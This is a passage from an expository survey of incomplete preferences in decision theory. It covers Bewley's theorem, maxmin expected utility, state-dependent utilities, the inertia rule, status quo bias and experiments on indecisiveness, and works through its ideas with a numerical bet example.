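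By monotonicity, we can then replace each lottery with its expected utility, so an act becomes a list of numbers, one for each state. The proof then uses the same cone of preferred differences as the theorem for lotteries, and each separating surface gives a set of weights on the states. Monotonicity also rules out negative weights, because an act that does at least as well in every state must be weakly preferred. We can therefore rescale the weights to add up to 1, which makes them probabilities.

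Non-triviality rules out a constant utility function, which would be compatible with any set of probabilities. Given the other conditions, the set P is unique, and the utility function is unique up to the choice of zero point and unit. If the agent could rank all acts, not only constant ones, P would contain a single distribution and the representation would reduce to standard expected utility.

Bewley's own version differs from that of Gilboa and colleagues in taking strict preference as basic and assuming finitely many states, all with positive probability. His agent strictly prefers f to g when f has a higher expected utility under every distribution in the set. In their version, a strict preference requires only that f do at least as well under every distribution and better under at least one.

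### A bet with a probability between 0.3 and 0.6

Suppose that a bet pays $100 if an event E happens and nothing otherwise. The agent's set contains every probability of E from 0.3 to 0.6, and her utility is linear, so we can measure it in dollars. If E has probability p, the expected utility of the bet is

100p + 0(1 − p) = 100p.

A cash payment of c has utility c whatever the value of p. She weakly prefers the bet when 100p ≥ c for every p in the range, which means c ≤ 30, because 100p is smallest at p = 0.3. She weakly prefers the cash when c ≥ 100p for every p, which means c ≥ 60, because 100p is largest at p = 0.6.

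| Cash offered | Her preference |
|---|---|
| Below $30 | She strictly prefers the bet |
| Between $30 and $60 | She has a gap |
| Above $60 | She strictly prefers the cash |

At exactly $30, the bet ties with the cash at p = 0.3 and beats it at every other probability. She therefore strictly prefers the bet in the version by Gilboa and colleagues, but in Bewley's she ranks neither option above the other. The same difference arises at $60.

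This gap passes the small-improvement test. If we raise the prize to $101, the bet pays more if E happens and no less otherwise, so she strictly prefers it to the original. But its expected utility ranges from 30.3 to 60.6, so she still can't rank it against $45.

Two acts can have overlapping ranges of expected utility without leaving a gap in her preferences. Suppose an act pays $50 if E happens and $20 if it doesn't. Its expected utility is 20 + 30p, which ranges from 29 to 38 and overlaps the range for the original bet. She still strictly prefers the original bet, because 100p exceeds 20 + 30p whenever p is above 2/7, or about 0.286, and the lowest probability she considers is 0.3. The rule compares the two acts at the same probability each time, not the worst case for one with the best case for the other.

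She can also prefer a mixture of two bets to an option that she can't rank against either bet alone. A bet of $100 *against* E has an expected utility between 40 and 70, so she cannot rank it against $45 either. But if a fair coin decides which of the two bets she gets, she has a 50% chance of $100 whether or not E happens. The mixture has an expected utility of 50 at every p, so she strictly prefers it to $45. *Monetary Policy-Making in the Presence of Knightian Uncertainty* (2000) illustrates the same effect geometrically, with two gambles that the agent can't compare with the status quo and a mixture that she prefers to it.

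Karni and Vierø (2022), in *Comparative Incompleteness*, suggest that an observer could find the numbers 0.3 and 0.6 by asking the agent to compare the bet with lotteries that pay the same prizes with a known probability r. Our agent prefers the bet when r is below 0.3, prefers the lottery when r is above 0.6, and can't rank the two when r is in between. They prove that the end points of this gap match the lowest and highest probabilities of E in the agent's set, whatever the two prizes are. Comparisons with cash are less informative because they also depend on her attitude to risk. If her utility were the square root of money, the bet would have an expected utility between 3 and 6, and the gap would run from $9 to $36.

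### Putting one value on the bet

In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler axiomatized a different rule, called maxmin expected utility. It values each act at its lowest expected utility over the set of probabilities, so the bet on E is worth 30 and the bet against E is worth 40. The ranking is complete because every act gets a single number. An agent who follows this rule strictly prefers $45 to the bet on E.

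Maxmin keeps completeness but has to weaken independence. Suppose an agent who follows the rule is indifferent between the bet against E and $40. Now mix each of them equally with the bet on E. The mixture of the two bets is worth 50, as we saw, while the mixture of the cash and the bet on E is worth 20 + 50p, which is only 35 in the worst case. The agent therefore prefers the first mixture, although independence requires indifference. This happens because the bet on E hedges the bet against E but cannot hedge cash. Gilboa and Schmeidler therefore required independence only for mixtures with constant acts, which hedge nothing.

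It's hard to call the hedger's change of mind a mistake, because her indifference came only from comparing worst cases. Bewley's agent avoids the problem by not declaring the two options equally good.

Gilboa and colleagues combine Bewley's approach with the maxmin approach by giving one agent two rankings. Her "objectively rational" preferences are the ones she could convince others are right. They are objective only in a modest sense, since other people would have to take her utility function as given. These preferences may be incomplete and satisfy Bewley's axioms. Her "subjectively rational" preferences are the ones that others couldn't convince her are wrong. These are complete, because she will eventually have to choose, and they satisfy the maxmin axioms.

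On their own, the two sets of axioms could produce two unrelated sets of probabilities. Two further conditions connect them:

- Consistency: if f is objectively at least as good as g, it is also subjectively at least as good.
- Caution: if g is not objectively at least as good as a constant act f, then f is subjectively at least as good as g.

The theorem is that the same set of probabilities then represents both rankings. We can check this with the bet on E. The bet is objectively at least as good as any cash amount up to $30, so by consistency it is also subjectively at least as good. For any larger amount, the bet is not objectively at least as good, so by caution she weakly prefers the cash. By continuity, she is indifferent between the bet and $30, which is the bet's maxmin value.

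Consistency is hard to reject, but caution is extreme, as Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose an agent knows nothing about the probabilities, and an act gives a utility of 1 in every state except one, where it gives slightly less than 0. The act has a higher expected utility than a guaranteed 0 under almost every distribution, but caution still requires her to weakly prefer the guaranteed 0. If we drop caution and keep the maxmin rule, she may use a smaller set of probabilities for her subjective preferences. She would value the bet at 40, for instance, if she used a range from 0.4 to 0.5. She could even choose a single probability from the original range, such as 0.45, and maximize expected utility.

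Maxmin is also not quite a completion of the incomplete ranking that Gilboa and colleagues use. At $30 she strictly prefers the bet under the objective ranking but is indifferent under the subjective one, which is maxmin. Maxmin does preserve every strict preference in Bewley's version, where she strictly prefers the bet only if it does better under every probability.

Gilboa and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci, describe a way to recover the incomplete objective ranking from the complete subjective one. One act is objectively at least as good as another if the agent still weakly prefers it, subjectively, however we mix both with a third act. For example, she prefers $45 to the bet on E. But if we mix each equally with the bet against E, the cash mixture has a worst case of 42.5 and the mixture of the two bets is worth 50. Her preference reverses,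 so $45 is not objectively at least as good as the bet on E.

### Can the standard of agreement vary?

Bewley's agent uses the same set of probabilities for every decision. Hill (2016), in *Incomplete preferences and confidence*, uses an urn with an unknown mix of black and white balls to argue that this is a problem. You have seen fifteen draws with replacement, nine of them black. A small bet pays $15 if the next ball is black and loses $10 if it is white. A large bet pays $1.5 million or loses $1 million in the same cases. With linear utility, both bets are favourable exactly when the probability of black is above 0.4.

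Independence requires you to treat the two bets alike, because the small one is equivalent to a 1 in 100,000 chance of the large one. Hill thinks it is reasonable to accept the small bet while having no preference about the large one, because a decision with higher stakes calls for more confidence in your beliefs. In his theory, independence and transitivity constrain the direction of any preference you have, but don't always force you to have one.

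This seems a fair description of how people treat evidence, but I am not sure it counts against independence. Much of our reluctance to risk a million dollars is ordinary risk aversion. Hill excludes this by stipulating linear utility, but it is difficult to exclude from our intuitions. His alternative also has a drawback, since you might prefer each bet to a slightly smaller one, all the way from nothing to the large bet, and still have no preference between the large bet and nothing.

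Another way to relax the theorem is to tolerate small shortfalls. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) studies variational Bewley preferences, in which some distributions count for less than others. The agent weakly prefers f to g when, for every p,

EU_p(f) + c(p) ≥ EU_p(g),

where c(p) is the shortfall she will tolerate at p. Suppose that she tolerates a shortfall of 5 at a probability of 0.25. If f falls short of g by 4 there, and g falls short of h by 4, she may weakly prefer f to g and g to h. But f falls short of h by 8, so she doesn't weakly prefer f to h. It turns out that variational Bewley preferences are transitive only if they are ordinary Bewley preferences, and the same is true of independence.

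Nakamura and Yanagita (2025), in *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity*, instead use several sets of probabilities, each of which we can think of as one expert's opinion. The agent weakly prefers f to g if at least one expert finds f at least as good as g under every probability in that expert's set. With one expert, this is a Bewley preference. If each expert has a single probability, f only has to be at least as good as g under one of these probabilities, so the agent's preferences are complete but may be intransitive, much like those of the cocoa drinker under the permissive rule of Hara and colleagues.

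Consider two experts who put the probability of E at 0.3 to 0.4 and at 0.5 to 0.6. Given a choice between the bet and $45, the first expert supports the cash and the second supports the bet, so the agent is indifferent. She is also indifferent between the bet and $41, and between the bet and $49. She therefore considers $41 at least as good as the bet, and the bet at least as good as $49, although she prefers $49 to $41.

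Nakamura and Yanagita show that an agent can avoid such reversals by also applying a second test, which requires each expert to have at least one probability that supports the comparison. In the example, she then weakly prefers the bet only when the cash is at most $40, and the cash only when it is at least $50. Between those amounts, she can't compare the two. If passing either test is enough, her preferences are complete, but the reversals can return. They also describe a rule that averages the results of the two tests and gives complete preferences without these reversals.

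When a group has to form its own set of probabilities from those of its members, unanimity can be misleading. The members may all favour the same act for incompatible reasons, which economists call spurious unanimity. Kurata and Nakamura discuss a result by Danan, Gajdos, Hill and Tallon (2016) that uses a weaker unanimity principle to take this problem into account. Under this principle, each of the group's probability distributions must be an average of distributions that its members hold. If our two experts formed a group, its range could lie anywhere between 0.3 and 0.6, including around 0.45, which neither expert considers possible.

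### When tastes vary as well

In Bewley's theorem, every gap in a person's preferences comes from her beliefs. This fits well with an example from Gilboa and colleagues, in which someone renting a car can't decide between a small one that is easy to park and a larger one that is more comfortable on long trips. She may be undecided because she doesn't know how much driving she will do. But someone choosing between steak and lobster at a familiar restaurant may know everything relevant about both and still be undecided. It seems forced to say that she is uncertain which dish will give her more well-being.

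Ok, Ortoleva and Riella (2012), in *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty*, distinguish indecisiveness in beliefs from indecisiveness in tastes. An agent who is indecisive only in beliefs has a set of probability distributions and one utility function, as in Bewley's theorem. An agent who is indecisive only in tastes has one probability distribution and a set of utility functions. They show that, given independence and continuity, an agent fits one of these two models exactly when the agent's preferences satisfy a partial form of completeness.

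Galaabaatar and Karni (2013), in *Subjective Expected Utility With Incomplete Preferences*, allow indecisiveness about both probabilities and utilities. The agent strictly prefers f to g when f has higher expected utility for every pair of a probability distribution and a utility function in the representation. According to *Certainty Equivalent and Utility Indifference Pricing for Incomplete Preferences* (2019), their result requires a finite set of prizes, whereas the theorems of Ok and colleagues for each kind of indecisiveness allow any compact set.

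Suppose our agent is now unsure whether her utility is linear or the square root of money. The bet on E is worth between $30 and $60 to her with linear utility, and between $9 and $36 with square-root utility, so she cannot rank it against any amount between $9 and $60. The method of Karni and Vierø still separates the effects of her beliefs and her tastes. If we compare the bet with lotteries that have the same prizes, she still cannot rank it against those with a winning probability between 0.3 and 0.6. If we compare a 50% chance of $100 with cash, she cannot rank it against amounts between $25 and $50, and this gap can come only from her tastes.

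It also matters which beliefs go with which tastes. Let coffee have utility 1 and tea 0, and suppose a bet gives cocoa if E happens and tea otherwise. The probability of E is 0.3 or 0.6, and the utility of cocoa is 0.4 or 0.7. If all four combinations are possible, the bet's expected utility ranges from 0.12 to 0.42. But if the agent represents two people, one who thinks E is unlikely and likes cocoa more (0.3 and 0.7) and one who thinks E is likely and likes cocoa less (0.6 and 0.4), the expected utility is either 0.21 or 0.24.

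### Probability–utility pairs and state-dependent utilities

So far, each function in the representation has combined one probability distribution with one utility function, and the utility of a prize has not depended on the state. But prizes can be worth more in some states than in others, as an umbrella is when it rains. A state-dependent utility assigns a number v(s, c) to receiving prize c in state s. It is a probability–utility pair if we can write it as

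v(s, c) = p(s)u(c),

with the same u in every state. Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, examines when incomplete preferences have a representation made up entirely of such pairs.

The difficulty is that an average of two pairs is usually not a pair. Take the two people who disagree about E and cocoa, and average their values of v:

| | Probability of E | Utility of cocoa if E | Utility of cocoa if not E |
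|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Second person | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.59 |

Neither person thinks the value of cocoa depends on E, but in the average it does. As with the cocoa drinker's functions, adding the average to the representation changes no preferences. But the separating hyperplane theorem works with convex sets, which contain all such averages, so it does not by itself give a set of genuine pairs.

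Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane used a different method of proof in 1995, and showed that the problem is delicate. One of their examples has two states and three prizes. The best prize has utility 1, the worst has utility 0, and the third is in between. The agent starts with two pairs, each made up of a probability and a utility function. One pair gives the first state a probability of 0.1 and the middle prize a utility of 0.1, and the other gives them 0.3 and 0.4. She strictly prefers one option to another when it has higher expected utility under both pairs.

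Now suppose she also strictly prefers the middle prize to a 10% chance of the best prize, and strictly prefers a 40% chance of the best prize to the middle one. Each pair makes one of these comparisons a tie, so neither pair now fits her preferences. The averages between them still fit, but they are all state-dependent. Seidenfeld and colleagues therefore allowed "almost state-independent" utilities, which can come as close to a pair as we like.

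Nau uses weak preferences, which lead to a different result in the same example. In the 2003 conference version, Nau supposes that the agent judges the middle prize at least as good as an 11% chance of the best prize. This rules out the first pair. Applying the usual state-independence axiom repeatedly then raises the lower limit on the prize's utility from 0.11 to 0.135, then to 0.202, 0.299, 0.365 and so on towards 0.4. Only the second pair remains, so adding this one modest judgment makes the agent's preferences complete.

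Under the usual axiom, if the agent prefers one constant lottery to another given some event with positive lower probability, she must have the same preference given any other event. When preferences are complete, this guarantees a single probability–utility pair. Without completeness, Nau proves only that the representation contains at least one such pair. The others may be state-dependent, because the agent may have too few preferences between constant lotteries for the axiom to rule this out.

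Nau's counterexample has three states, each with a probability of at least 0.1. An act X gives the worst prize in state 1, the middle prize in state 2 and the best prize in state 3. The agent judges X at least as good as a 50% chance of the best prize. Let d be its advantage in expected utility over that lottery. Two further judgments imply that

d ≥ p₁(0.9 − u₁) and d ≥ p₂(u₂ − 0.1),

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of states 1 and 2, and u₁ and u₂ are the utilities of the middle prize in those states. In a probability–utility pair, u₁ and u₂ are equal. A single number can't be both at least 0.9 and at most 0.1, so one of the right-hand sides must be positive, and X must be strictly better than the 50% chance. Nau calculates that every pair consistent with the judgments gives X an expected utility of at least 0.564.

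A state-dependent utility can set u₁ at 0.9 and u₂ at 0.1, which makes both right-hand sides zero. With probabilities of 0.41, 0.1 and 0.49, the expected utility of X is then 0.5. The usual axiom doesn't exclude this function. So if the alternative to X is a 54% chance of the best prize, the agent can't rank the two, even though X has the higher expected utility under every genuine probability-utility pair.

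Nau proposes a stronger axiom to close such gaps. It lets the agent carry a comparison of constant lotteries from one event to another, even when the comparison is part of a larger one between non-constant acts, as long as its weight is adjusted for the probabilities of the two events. Under this axiom, the agent's preferences can be represented by probability–utility pairs alone. In the example, one round of applying the axiom raises the lower limit for X from 0.5 to 0.54, and further rounds bring the limit towards 0.564. Duarte needed a stronger condition in the quantum version of the theorem for much the same reason.

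Even a genuine pair may not reveal what the agent believes. As Nau points out, we have assumed that the best and worst prizes have the same utilities in every state. If money were twice as valuable to our original agent when E happens, a probability range of about 0.18 to 0.43 would explain all her preferences about the bet just as well as 0.3 to 0.6. Some theorists avoid this assumption. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), for instance, models preferences over acts without state independence.

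Seidenfeld has suggested closing the gaps in Nau's example by indirect reasoning. If the other axioms rule out a weak preference for the 54% chance over X, the agent must strictly prefer X. This rule gives the same representation as Nau's stronger axiom. The argument for it is that if she could never coherently prefer the 54% chance, it would be strange for her to choose it. Nau replies that this assumes too close a link between preference and choice, because an agent with gaps may choose an option without preferring it. I think Nau is right, because Seidenfeld's rule would bring back part of the completeness axiom.

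## The inertia rule and the evidence that people follow it

Suppose that our agent owns the bet on E, which pays $100 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.6, and someone offers her $45 for it. Her preferences don't rank the bet against the $45, so they don't determine whether she sells. Beresteanu and Rigotti (2021) point out in *Identification of Incomplete Preferences* that once we allow for gaps in preferences, we can infer from a choice only that the agent did not strictly prefer any of the options she passed over to the one she chose. To predict whether our agent will sell, we need a further rule.

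Bewley's inertia rule assumes that one of the options is the status quo, and that the agent accepts an alternative only if she strictly prefers it. The rule doesn't follow from the axioms of Bewley's theorem, which do not mention a status quo.

### Two prices for one bet

Our agent cannot rank the bet against cash amounts between $30 and $60, so under the inertia rule she buys the bet only below $30 and sells it only above $60.

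| Price | If she owns the bet | If she doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Below $30 | She keeps it | She buys it |
| Between $30 and $60 | She keeps it | She doesn't buy it |
| Above $60 | She sells it | She doesn't buy it |

Two people with these preferences will never trade the bet with each other, because the owner wants more than $60 and the other person will pay less than $30. If the market price rises from $35 to $55, neither will buy or sell.

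Karni and Vierø use the difference between the two prices, here $30, to measure how incomplete someone's preferences are about a bet. They trace the idea to Peter Walley's 1991 work on imprecise probabilities, in which he defined the lower and upper probabilities of an event by the highest buying price and the lowest selling price of a bet on it. In a simple investment model, they find that more incomplete preferences make an investor slower to react to price changes and make the investor's holdings harder to predict.

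An agent who follows the maxmin rule buys and sells the bet at the same price. She values it at its worst case, $30, so she buys it for anything less and, if she owns it, sells it for anything more. She asks for more if she has only cash and must *issue* the bet, which means paying out $100 if E happens. Her worst case is then that E has probability 0.6, so she wants more than $60. Bewley's agent wants more than $60 in both cases, because selling the bet and issuing it change her position by the same amount in every state, and by independence only the change matters to her.

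### Choosing any undominated option

A more permissive rule lets the agent choose any undominated option. At $45 she may keep the bet or sell it, and if she doesn't own it, she may buy it or not. When there are only two options, an agent who follows the inertia rule always chooses an undominated one, so she also satisfies the permissive rule.

The permissive rule makes no prediction inside a gap. Beresteanu and Rigotti consider a policy that makes one option more attractive to everyone. If preferences are complete, at least as many people will choose that option as before. But if people have gaps and may choose any undominated option, fewer could choose it. For example, if we raise the prize of the bet to $101, more owners might sell it for $45 than before. The inertia rule excludes this, because an owner who would have kept the original bet has even less reason to give up the improved one.

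The permissive rule also exposes the agent to the kind of money pump that the inertia rule blocks. For example, she might buy the bet for $55 and then sell it for $35.

With more than two options, however, the inertia rule is incomplete as stated. Suppose the would-be lawyer has job A−, and A and A+ are both available. She strictly prefers A to A−, so the rule allows her to take A, although A+ is better still. We need to add a condition on how she chooses among the improvements.

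### Models of choice with a status quo

Economists have proposed several ways to fill this in. They describe each decision by its menu and which option on it, if any, is the status quo. Yusufcan Masatlioglu and Efe Ok introduced this framework in their 2005 paper *Rational choice with status quo bias*. In their model, an agent gives up the status quo only for an option that beats it on every one of several criteria.

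Their later and more general model, which Masatlioglu and Ok (2013), in *A Canonical Model of Choice with Initial Endowments*, call canonical, uses a single utility function U and a constraint. With no status quo, the agent simply picks the option on the menu with the highest U. If x is the status quo, she picks the option with the highest U from a smaller set, Q(x), which contains x and whatever is appealing from the perspective of x. For finitely many options, the model follows from three axioms:

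- Consistency: among menus with the same status quo, the agent satisfies the standard Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference.
- Weak status quo bias: if the agent is willing to give up x for y, she is also willing to choose y over x when neither is the status quo. If she is willing to choose y in that case, she is willing to keep it when she already has it.
- Status quo irrelevance: a status quo that is bad enough doesn't affect her choice among the other options.

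To illustrate the third axiom, they imagine someone with job offers in Boston and San Diego who will be homeless if she declines both. The fact that homelessness is the default shouldn't affect which job she chooses. But they admit that the example is extreme. If she already had a job in New York that she was sure to leave, that job might still affect how she compared the two offers.

The general model barely restricts Q(x). A stronger axiom requires an agent who is willing to choose an option when it isn't the status quo to choose only that option when it is. Q(x) then contains exactly the options that dominate x on some set of criteria, so we again have a multi-utility representation. The would-be lawyer, for example, could use her two scores as the criteria and their total as U. If she has no job, she chooses A+ over B because its total is 6 and B's is 4. If she already has B, she keeps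 it because A+ has a lower second score.

Gerasimou (2015), in *Asymmetric Dominance, Deferral and Status Quo Bias*, does not use U. The agent has one incomplete ranking and gives up the status quo only for an option that she strictly prefers to it and that no other option on the menu dominates. This rules out moving from A− to A when A+ is available. Suppose the lawyer's current job scores zero on both counts and she can move to A+ or B. In Gerasimou's model she may take either job, because both are better than her current one and neither dominates the other. In the canonical model, with the total score as U, she must take A+.

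The models also differ on what a choice reveals when there is no status quo. In Gerasimou's model, an agent who would choose only A+ from A+ and B when she has no status quo strictly prefers A+ to B, so she must also be willing to give up B for A+. The lawyer who takes A+ when she has no job but won't leave B for it violates this condition. According to Gerasimou, she should have put off the first decision.

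Bossert and Suzumura (2007), in *Non-deteriorating Choice Without Full Transitivity*, impose a much weaker requirement, that the agent's choice be at least as good as a reference option, such as the status quo. They assume that she is never indifferent between two different options, since an agent indifferent between all options would satisfy the requirement whatever she chose.

Completeness makes no difference to which choices meet this requirement. If an agent's choices fit some preference relation without cycles, they also fit a complete and transitive one. Suppose we list every swap the agent makes as a preference for what she receives over what she gives up. If the list contains no cycles, we can extend it to a complete ranking by Szpilrajn's theorem, and every swap is still an improvement on that ranking.

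So we can't discover gaps by looking only at the trades an agent accepts, but under the inertia rule, the trades she refuses are also informative. Suppose the lawyer won't give up A for B, and that if she had B, she wouldn't give it up for A+. This is the small-improvement test again, with refusals in place of reported preferences. If her preferences are transitive, she must have a gap between A and B.

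### What counts as the status quo

The inertia rule makes no predictions until we identify the status quo. Bossert and Suzumura mention several candidates, including the bundle of goods someone starts with and whatever they chose at the previous stage. Masatlioglu and Ok also count defaults and cite evidence that American employees tend to stay with the default retirement plan.

These candidates for the status quo can conflict. Suppose an employer enrols a new employee in a pension plan unless she opts out, and she can't rank joining against not joining. Under the inertia rule, she opts out if the status quo is what she has now, which is no pension, but joins if it is the default. A plan could also be the status quo. If our agent had planned to sell her bet for $45, sticking to the status quo would mean selling it. A later section covers this version of the rule.

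Sometimes the status quo is not having chosen anything. Gerasimou distinguishes someone who has one insurance policy and is considering others from someone uninsured who is considering the same policies. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* retells a well-known story about the economist Thomas Schelling, who went to buy an encyclopedia and found two attractive ones. He couldn't decide between them and left with neither, although he would have happily bought either one had it been the only one there.

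The inertia rule doesn't explain this. If the status quo is having no encyclopedia, both encyclopedias are strictly better, and the rule allows Schelling to buy either. Gerasimou therefore uses a separate rule for such cases, in which the agent chooses an undominated option only if it dominates something else on the menu, and otherwise defers. This implies that Schelling would have bought one of the encyclopedias if the shop had also stocked a slightly worse version of it. Gerasimou's rule is hard to defend as a standard of rationality, but it fits experiments by Ravi Dhar and Itamar Simonson, in which adding a dominated option had a stronger effect when people could defer.

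### Mugs and money

The best-known evidence of a status quo effect comes from an experiment, published in 1990, in which Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler gave mugs to randomly chosen participants. Gal (2006) reports in *A psychological law of inertia and the illusion of loss aversion* that owners wanted about $7 to part with a mug, whereas people without one would pay only about $3. An earlier experiment by Knetsch used two goods and no prices. Masatlioglu and Ok report that about half of the participants chose the first good when they started with nothing, but around 90% kept it when they already had it. Masatlioglu and Ok also cite critical work by Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler on experiments of this kind.

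The usual explanation is loss aversion, the theory that people weigh losses more than equal gains. Suppose that a loss counts 1.53 times as much as a gain, and that gaining a mug is as good as gaining $4.58. An owner then needs 1.53 × 4.58, or about $7, to make up for losing the mug. A buyer who experiences spending money as a loss will pay at most 4.58/1.53, or about $3. But the two prices would be the same if people can't rank a mug against any amount from $3 to $7 and follow the inertia rule, so we can't determine which explanation is right from the prices alone.

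Mandler (2004), in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, argues that incomplete preferences explain status quo maintenance better than preferences that change with what a person owns. If preferences change with ownership, one person with different endowments is in effect several agents, and we can't test many claims about their preferences or judge whether a decision made them better or worse off. Incomplete preferences can explain the same behaviour without any change in preferences. Keeping the status quo is then consistent with self-interest, and we have no reason to expect people to grow out of it.

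These are good reasons to prefer that explanation if both fit the data equally well, but they don't show that it's true. People's preferences might really change when they acquire a mug. An agent can also show status quo bias without having separate buying and selling prices. In the general version of Masatlioglu and Ok's model, for example, someone might refuse to swap a mug for a chocolate bar, or the bar for the mug, and still have a single price for mugs.

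Gal tried to find a case where inertia and loss aversion make different predictions. He asked 110 students to imagine that they owned a quarter minted in Denver or in Philadelphia, and to say whether they would swap it for one from the other city. Over 85% kept their own coin. Loss aversion doesn't predict this, since people don't normally think of exchanging one quarter for another as a loss.

The result supports inertia, but not incomplete preferences. The students were presumably indifferent between the coins, and would have swapped for an extra cent. Gal replies that exact indifference between different goods is rare, so we need vague preferences to explain why people so often keep what they have. But indifference may not be so rare. In the experiment in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, for 83% of the people in one group, the preferences that best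 fitted their choices included at least one indifference.

Gal also discusses apparent counter-evidence from Dubourg, Jones-Lee and Loomes. In 1994, they asked people for ranges instead of exact prices, including the most they would definitely pay and the least they would definitely not pay. They expected the buying and selling ranges to overlap if vague preferences caused the difference in prices, but the whole buying range tended to be well below the selling range.

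But that is what we should expect if people follow the inertia rule. Our agent has a wide gap in her preferences between the bet and cash, but she is quite definite that she won't pay more than $30 for the bet or sell it for less than $60. If she were slightly unsure of these limits, she would report one narrow range around $30 and another around $60. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* reports that other studies of vague preferences have found mixed results on how much vagueness contributes to the difference between buying and selling prices.

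### Separating gaps from indifference

A direct test of the inertia rule would give some people A and others B, then check whether both groups refuse to swap even when we sweeten the offer a little. Most experiments on incomplete preferences instead give people no status quo and let them avoid a choice or say that they can't make it. These experiments can provide evidence that preferences are incomplete, but not of what people do when they have a status quo.

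Even gaps in preferences are hard to establish, because one can always reinterpret inconsistent choices as indifference. *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) quotes a 1959 warning from Donald Davidson and Jacob Marschak that if we treat everyone who chooses first one option and then the other as indifferent, we will probably find indifference everywhere.

Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006), in *Are preferences complete?*, used a small bonus to rule out indifference. Their subjects could commit to a lottery, commit to a sum of money, or keep both options open for a week. Committing added the bonus to the prizes. Someone indifferent between the lottery and the money should take either one with the bonus, so the experimenters interpreted waiting as a sign that the subject could not rank the two. They concluded that preferences are "significantly incomplete".

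But people with complete preferences might also want to wait, for instance because they will know next week whether they need the cash. Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, object that the conclusion depends on an assumed link between incomplete preferences and a desire for flexibility.

Their own experiment uses two urns, each with 100 red and black balls. A subject wins €15 if a ball of her chosen colour comes out of the urn she picks. One urn has an unknown mix of colours, which stays the same throughout. The other has a known mix, which changes in steps of five balls over 21 decisions, from all red to all black. In each decision, the subject can choose either urn or say that she is indifferent, in which case a fair random device chooses for her.

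An agent with a single value for the unknown urn can be indifferent at most once, even if she is a maxmin agent. But if she thinks the chance of drawing her colour from the unknown urn is between 30% and 60%, she has a gap in her preferences whenever the known chance is 35%, 40%, 45%, 50% or 55%. She might choose the indifference option all five times.

Of the 55 subjects, the main analysis includes the 35 who avoided obvious mistakes in the first and last decisions. Among them, 23% never chose the indifference option, 29% chose it once and 48% chose it at least twice. The results for all 55 were similar. Cettolin and Riedl then tested some other explanations:

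- **Mistakes.** A second group chose between the known urn and a certain €7.50. If people were choosing the indifference option by mistake when two options were close in value, they should have done so here too. But 90% chose it at most once.
- **Insensitivity to probability.** Some people may hardly notice the difference between, say, 40% and 45%. Only 3 of the 17 subjects who chose the option repeatedly were insensitive enough for this to explain their choices.
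- **A bigger prize.** A third group could win €20 from the unknown urn. Gaps should then appear at higher known chances of winning, and significantly more people did choose the indifference option at 55% and 60%.

Some people may choose the random device because they like to leave things to chance. Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, tested this by seeing whether the repeat users would pay a small amount to have the device decide. About a third were always willing to pay, which suggests a taste for randomizing. About half never were, and this group, roughly a quarter of all subjects, showed a pattern that fits incomplete preferences but not a taste for randomizing. Some of those who paid may also have had incomplete preferences, because two options can remain incomparable when a small fee makes one of them slightly worse.

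Cettolin and Riedl rule out intransitive indifference only for choices that involve known risks and certain payments, so their experiment does not exclude it for the unknown urn. Under the permissive rule of Hara and colleagues, an agent who is unsure of the probabilities is indifferent across a range of known chances and would report indifference every time.

*Choice, deferral, and consistency* describes a related experiment in which Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva let people choose the probability of receiving each of two lotteries. Many chose to randomize over a wide range of decisions. But Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledged that people with complete preferences that violate independence might do the same.

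Abul Naga and Papi (2019), in *Incomplete Preferences and Learning over a Finite Choice Set*, report that Qiu and Ong designed a 2017 experiment to separate indifference from indecisiveness and found strong evidence of indecisiveness. Qiu (2019), in *Indecisiveness*, has since developed a way to measure indecisiveness that gives people an incentive to answer truthfully. The method assumes that people start with incomplete preferences and try to complete them, and an experiment provided some support for this model.

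### Headsets, gambles and ballots

In the experiments in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, subjects chose from menus of two to five real headsets with similar prices but different features. One group had to choose every time, while the other could defer at a cost of £1 in the first experiment and 50p in the second. About a third of those who could defer did so at least once, and they deferred on nearly half of the menus.

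If people have gaps in their preferences, forcing them to choose should make their choices less consistent. Across the two experiments, 57% of the 128 people who had to choose were fully consistent, compared with 71% of the 154 who could defer. The difference was largest among those who scored as most indecisive on a personality questionnaire, where 47% of those who had to choose were fully consistent, compared with 78% of those who could defer. Among the most decisive third, the rates were about the same in both groups.

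Part of the overall difference arises because people who make fewer choices have fewer opportunities to contradict themselves. After a correction for how often random choices would pass the test, the scores were much closer, at 0.57 for forced choice and 0.61 for free choice. The reasons for deferring are also uncertain. In the first experiment, subjects could try on the headsets before their final decision, so it could make sense to pay for the extra information. The second experiment removed this opportunity and people still deferred, but some may just have wanted to avoid the effort of choosing.

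In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) asked 639 subjects to compare gambles whose payoffs depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. Subjects could rank either gamble higher, rank the two exactly the same, or say that they didn't know how to rank them. To encourage honest answers, the experimenters estimated each person's preferences from their rankings, leaving out the "don't know" answers, and paid them according to what the estimate implied about a different choice.

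Thirty-nine percent of subjects gave this answer at least once, but it made up only about 3% of all answers. Subjects seemed to understand the difference between the last two options, since almost everyone who compared a gamble with itself ranked the two the same. When the experimenters made the gambles more complex and ambiguous, the share who gave this answer at least once rose to 76%.

The same people also compared the gambles without the last two options, and 95% of them reversed at least one strict preference between the two rounds. Nielsen and Rigotti treat these reversals as indirect evidence of gaps, which would mean nearly everyone has some. That seems too strong, because people who answer 100 questions about gambles will make some careless mistakes. But reversals were most common on the questions where other people said they didn't know, so carelessness is unlikely to be the whole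 explanation.

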